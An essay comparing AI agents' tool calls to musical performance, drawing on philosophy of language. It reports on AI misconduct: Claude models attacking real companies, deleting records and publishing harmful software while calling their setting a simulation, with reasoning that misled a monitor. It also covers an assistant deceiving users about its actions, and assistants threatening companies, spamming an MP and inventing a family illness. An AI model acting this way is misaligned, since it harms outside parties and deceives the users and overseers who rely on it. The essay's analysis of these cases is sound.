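Hydari and Iqbal explain why a saved seed makes a run repeatable. Two copies of a model that start with the same text compute the same probabilities. The seed starts their random number generators in the same state, so they produce the same number and both copies get the same token. The texts still match and both generators have advanced by one step, so the same reasoning applies to every later token.

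The assumption that the same text always gives the same probabilities can fail because of batching and stored keys and values. LMSYS made runs repeatable even at temperatures above 0 by combining arithmetic that avoids the batching problem with a separate seed for each request.

You can hear Jarrett's Cologne concert again by playing the recording or by listening to a pianist who has learned the transcription. Nobody is improvising in either case. Rerunning a language model with the same seed is different from both. The recording contains the sounds, but the seed contains none of the words, so the machine has to compute the whole reply again. If someone changes the prompt, the reply changes to suit it, whereas a recording plays the same sounds whatever the circumstances. Unlike the pianist, who has the transcription, the machine has no copy of the earlier reply to follow.

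For a better comparison, suppose someone could put Jarrett back into exactly the state he was in before the first note, at the same piano and in front of the same audience, and he played the same notes again. He wouldn't remember the first time, and he would make every choice as he played. It seems natural to say that he had improvised twice, even though anyone who remembered the first concert would know what was coming.

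The seed fixes all the random numbers before the first word appears, as a pianola roll fixes the notes. This is true of both the original run and the replay. The generator produces the same sequence each time, and the only difference is that somebody kept the seed. So if fixed random numbers make the replay playback, the original run was playback too.

An engineer could avoid this result by taking the random numbers from a physical process such as radioactive decay. The draws would then not be fixed beforehand, and a replay would have to read them from a stored list. This difference between the original and the replay might matter. But it would be strange if changing the source of the random numbers made a chatbot an improviser, since every other step of the computation would be the same.

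## Checking the comparison against runs that act in the world

Many language models can now take actions such as ordering a pizza, because developers connect them to programs that carry out instructions, known as *tool calls*, in the models' output. Rerunning a chatbot from a saved seed may order a second pizza if the first run ordered one, whereas it does no harm if the first run only produced a poem.

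### How a model books a table

OpenAI's Dots are personal assistants that work through tool calls. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for tasks such as scheduling meetings and arranging travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets it use (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). It can also sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

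Suppose a user asks an assistant like this to book a table for four at eight on Friday. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. The model receives the request, together with the company's instructions and a list of the available tools. It outputs a call to search a restaurant's website for free tables, and the inference run ends.
2. A separate program reads the call and carries out the search.
3. The program adds the result to the text, say "8:00 full, 8:30 free".
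4. A new run starts on the longer text. The model may now output a call that books the 8:30 table, or a message asking the user whether 8:30 is all right.
5. The loop continues until the model outputs a reply with no tool call in it.

So the task takes a chain of runs, although engineers often call the whole chain a run too. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI describing the same loop in an older product from 2025, which could download a file, run a command on it and view the output before deciding what to do next.

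The loop can also be written as two equations. Let $c_k$ be the text before step $k$, $y_k$ the model's output, $r_k$ the result that comes back, and $w_k$ the state of the world, including tables, inboxes and bank balances:

$$(r_k, w_{k+1}) = F(w_k, y_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k + y_k + r_k$$

The plus signs join pieces of text, and $F$ stands for whatever the restaurant, the bank and everyone else do in response to the call. The weights fix the probabilities for $y_k$ but not $F$, so no one could work out from the weights alone whether the user will get a table.

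### Three differences from a concert

An orchestra that plays every note of Beethoven's Fifth correctly has given a correct performance, even if the hall is empty. But an assistant asked to book a restaurant table for Friday can compute every probability correctly and still fail to get the table. Its final reply may announce a booking that doesn't exist, so a tester has to check the restaurant's bookings as well as the model's text. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done.

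Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), from a company that sells an assistant, adds that an assistant can fail by doing something the user never agreed to. An assistant that got the table by paying a large deposit without asking would have finished the task but still let the user down. Concerts also have aims beyond playing the right notes, such as selling tickets, but a concert is still a performance of the Fifth if it loses money.

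Replies from the world also shape what the model does next. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had ended. The assistants could read the live web, but the testers intercepted every outgoing message and used simulated recipients to reply. One assistant, Grok 4.7, sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of the local member of parliament. If the first reply had approved the refund, Grok would presumably have had no reason to write to that office.

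Musicians also respond to their surroundings. A singer may hold a high note longer when the audience cheers, and a jazz pianist may choose the next chord based on what the trumpeter has just played. But nothing the audience does changes which notes come next in Beethoven's Fifth. And the pianist hears only music from the trumpeter, whereas an assistant may get back a fraud warning from a bank.

Repetition matters more too. Three performances of the Fifth still leave one symphony, but a user who sends "book a table" three times may end up with three bookings. Computer scientists call an operation *idempotent* if doing it again changes nothing further:

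$$f(f(w)) = f(w)$$

Unsubscribing from a mailing list is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, but buying groceries isn't. Engineers can make a restaurant booking idempotent by attaching the same reference number to repeated requests, so that the restaurant's software ignores the extra ones. This depends on both the assistant and the restaurant's software, and the model's weights don't guarantee it.

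Reusing a saved seed doesn't guarantee the same text when a run acts in the world. If the first run booked the last free table at a restaurant, the second run's search returns a different result, and the text differs from that point on. Concerts also have cumulative effects, such as tired players and ticket income, but nobody counts these as part of the symphony.

### When words are only part of a play

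A tool call is just text until a program carries it out, so it might seem no more of an action than a line in a play. The philosopher J. L. Austin discussed such lines in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), a book about utterances that do something instead of describing something. Someone who says "I promise to pay you back" has thereby made a promise, and bets and wedding vows work similarly. These words need the right circumstances, such as an accepted procedure and people entitled to take part in it. Austin said they are "hollow or void" when an actor speaks them on a stage, so two actors who exchange vows in a play don't become married.

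Assistants can also act through words alone. When the journalist Casey Newton tried out a Dot, it declined an invitation to appear on a radio show because the time clashed with Newton's schedule, and the show then had to find another guest.

In the train-ticket test, by contrast, three assistants threatened court proceedings, but no company received a threat. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations about an illness in the user's family and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. Because the organisations were simulated, none learned anything private. These messages had no more force than an actor's lines, but only because Vals AI intercepted them. Without the interception, they would have been real threats and disclosures, whether or not the assistants believed the recipients were real.

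### The incidents of 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which this kind of barrier was missing. Claude models were doing security exercises that required them to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they got into the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

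The models did not all make the same mistake:

- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had a similar name to the fictional one, and deleted some of its records. The model was like a demolition crew at the wrong address, which knows the house is real but thinks it has permission. Four separate runs attacked the same company.
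- An internal research model concluded that it was on a complete copy of the internet. It later realised that this was false and stopped, although in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real company's database. In its written reasoning it kept calling its surroundings a simulation, and it treated the systems that installed the software as scripted actors.

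The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely.

Mythos 5's reasoning sounds like a claim to be on Austin's stage. Promises made on a stage are hollow only because the actors and the audience share an understanding that nobody is really promising. A stabbing on stage is harmless because the knife has a retractable blade. If someone swaps in a real knife, the actor's belief that it is a prop won't protect the victim. Publishing harmful software is like the stabbing, because no shared understanding changes what the software does to the computers that install it.

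The actor's belief could still affect how much blame the actor deserves, if the belief was sincere and reasonable. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. By then, Anthropic had shown the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to separate instances of the same model. The instances judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled new evidence as real at only about 1 percent of its actions.

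Anthropic also reran the model from a point just before it settled on its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model's reasoning then mentioned that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but the model acted outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time either way. When the results included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The edited transcripts can't fully reproduce the original conditions, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest, but its stated belief seems to have had little influence on what it did.

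More realistic evidence might not have helped, because a good simulation could contain the same evidence. Donald Davidson imagined an actor playing a man who warns others of a fire. A real fire breaks out in the theatre, and the actor shouts "Fire!" and "I mean it!" at the audience, but his character would shout the same things. Mythos 5 was in the audience's position. It found that a public website behaved like the real one and treated this as a sign of an elaborate simulation.

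Someone who can't tell whether a target is real should consider what happens if they are wrong. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked how likely it was that the target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5 percent. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent. An actor who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a gun is loaded shouldn't fire it at a colleague, and shouldn't lower the estimate to justify firing.

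Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were fake. On Austin's view their words were presumably as hollow as an actor's, and nobody was hurt. Anthropic still finds it concerning that a model would infer that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, since models may not be able to tell when they are in one. This concern seems right. Like an actor who will stab people with any knife that looks fake, such a model is safe only as long as it never mistakes a real setting for a simulated one.

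A model's claim that nothing is real can also mislead whoever is watching it. Anthropic tested a language model as a monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it couldn't.

### Music that gives orders

Musical performances, like these runs, can have practical effects. An army bugler plays reveille to get soldiers out of bed, and if nobody wakes, the performance has failed in an important way even if every note was right. A crowd stands for an anthem, and wedding guests turn round when they hear the march because it means the couple is coming. During the Second World War, the BBC opened broadcasts to occupied Europe with the rhythm of the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth, because three short sounds and a long one are the letter V, for victory, in Morse code.

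Austin's distinction also applies within music. In Beethoven's opera *Fidelio*, a trumpet call announces a government minister's arrival, just in time to prevent a murder. The audience doesn't go outside to meet him, but the same call from the wall of a real fortress would have sent people running to the gate.

Musical performances and inference runs can both act either through people who understand them or through machines. A bugle call works only if people recognise it, and an assistant's emails need readers too. A program carries out a tool call without anyone understanding it, and musical sounds can also operate machines. In the 1950s, American long-distance telephone exchanges used a 2,600-hertz tone to signal that a line was free, and a boy named Joe Engressia discovered that he could cut off a call by whistling that note.

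The difference between music and tool use is therefore one of degree, though a large one. A bugler has a few dozen calls, and the army decided in advance how soldiers should respond to each. An assistant can combine searches, messages and payments in ways that nobody has listed. But the assistant is more like the bugler than an orchestra playing a symphony, because both must perform correctly and also produce the intended effect. A server can compute the right function without making a booking, just as a bugler can play the right notes without waking anyone.

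### Effects without meaning or intention

Perhaps a model doesn't really do anything with words because its words don't mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. What words mean on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have attitudes of the right kind.
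3. So their outputs have no meaning.

One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples is "There is something in the boot". A boot is footwear in Canada but can be the back of a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention settles which kind of English the sentence is in. In another example, Sita thinks an animal is trapped in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to mean that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge what Sita said to be false, even though her listeners' interpretation would make it true.

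A common objection to the second premise is that a model could borrow its meanings from other speakers, much as people can talk about Aristotle without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that if Sita merely repeats an overheard remark about a bat, the first speaker's intention determines what she has reported, so borrowing a meaning still depends on somebody's intention. They also claim that models learn only from text and so have no information about the things words refer to. This is easier to question, since many current models also process images and get results from tools.

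Suppose an assistant emails a British mechanic, "The keys are in the boot". If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the email means nothing, but the mechanic still opens the back of the car and finds the keys. They accept this sort of result because they think people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from meaningless outputs.

The effect of a tool call depends even less on what the model intends. The booking program accepts only one format, and a 4 in the right place reserves four seats because the programmers intended it to.

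Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, attributes more to models. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which an observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, as in the test for Chalmers's quasi-beliefs. But Dennett holds that if this predicts the system's behaviour much better than any other practicable method, the system really has those beliefs and desires. For instance, people who play against a chess computer have to consider whether it wants to capture their bishop.

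Dennett adds that we shouldn't attribute more detailed beliefs than we need to make the predictions. On his view, a thermostat believes only that "the something is too something", not that the room is too hot. Frankish concludes that even on this generous approach, language models have a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action.

Frankish's argument concerns chatbots that respond to text with text. A user may be able to predict an assistant's next step by supposing that it wants a table at eight and believes the restaurant is full. The intentional stance might therefore support attributing more intentional actions to Dots than to those chatbots.

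Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the model has said anything, while Frankish allows that it may have acted for a reason. On either view, the runs had effects in the world. The restaurant is holding a table for four, and the company that Opus 4.7 attacked has lost its records.

### Who answers for the outcome

In 2012 the viola player Christopher Goldscheider suffered hearing damage while sitting directly in front of the brass at a rehearsal of Wagner's *Die Walküre*. In 2018 the High Court in London held his employer, the Royal Opera House, liable. Wagner had written the loud brass parts and the brass players had played them, but the opera house was responsible for the conditions in the orchestra pit.

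Responsibilities in music are fairly settled. The composer is responsible for the piece, the performers for how they play it, and the venue or organiser for the safety of the people there. The people involved with a language model partly match these roles.

| Role in music | An assistant that books a table | The 2026 security exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | The developer, such as OpenAI | Anthropic |
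| Venue or organiser | The deployer, which for Dots is also OpenAI | Anthropic and its evaluation partner |
| Person who requests the piece | The user | Anthropic's testers |
| Performer | Nobody, unless the running system counts | Nobody, unless the running system counts |

A developer bears more responsibility than a composer, because a developer can train a model to respect limits and a symphony can't be trained. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises meant to teach it to respect limits and accept failure. It chose the version trained without them, partly because its employees found that version much more usable. It now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

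According to Anthropic's July report, the partner in the exercises was the company Irregular. The configuration mistake was in Irregular's environment, which makes the company something like a concert venue with a safety fault. But that fault doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model again took unauthorised actions. TechSpot reports that Anthropic called the first three incidents a "failure of operational security" and also admitted that its models aren't "perfectly aligned", so Anthropic accepts some blame as both organiser and developer.

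Users of Dots have some control over the outcome. In the US, they can approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices that the user's new television is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. A user who approves a request is responsible for it, much as someone who signs a letter drafted by an assistant is responsible for the letter. But Dots also carry out standing assignments while the app is closed, and a user who asks for one thing, such as help with a train ticket, hasn't agreed to unrelated actions, such as sending 50 emails to a politician.

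The comparison with music doesn't clearly settle who is responsible in such a case. If the run is a playback, as the lack of a performer's intention suggests, then whoever pressed "play" should answer for it. That is fair for a disc, because people can find out what is on it before they play it, but the user can't find out in advance what the assistant will send. If the run is a performance, then the performer, here the running system, should answer for it, but it has no money to pay damages and no legal standing.

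The model itself can't be to blame either if it is a function, since functions don't cause anything. Frankish, like Chalmers, looks for the agent among the model's instances instead. With Dots, it could also be hard to tell which model was involved, since OpenAI, according to Forlini, sends different tasks to different models to save computing power.

Lawyers would probably ask who could have foreseen the 50 emails, who could have prevented them, and what OpenAI or another company had promised its users. The answers depend on facts that have no equivalent at a concert, such as how the company tested the model, what limits it set on outgoing messages, and whether the user saw a warning.
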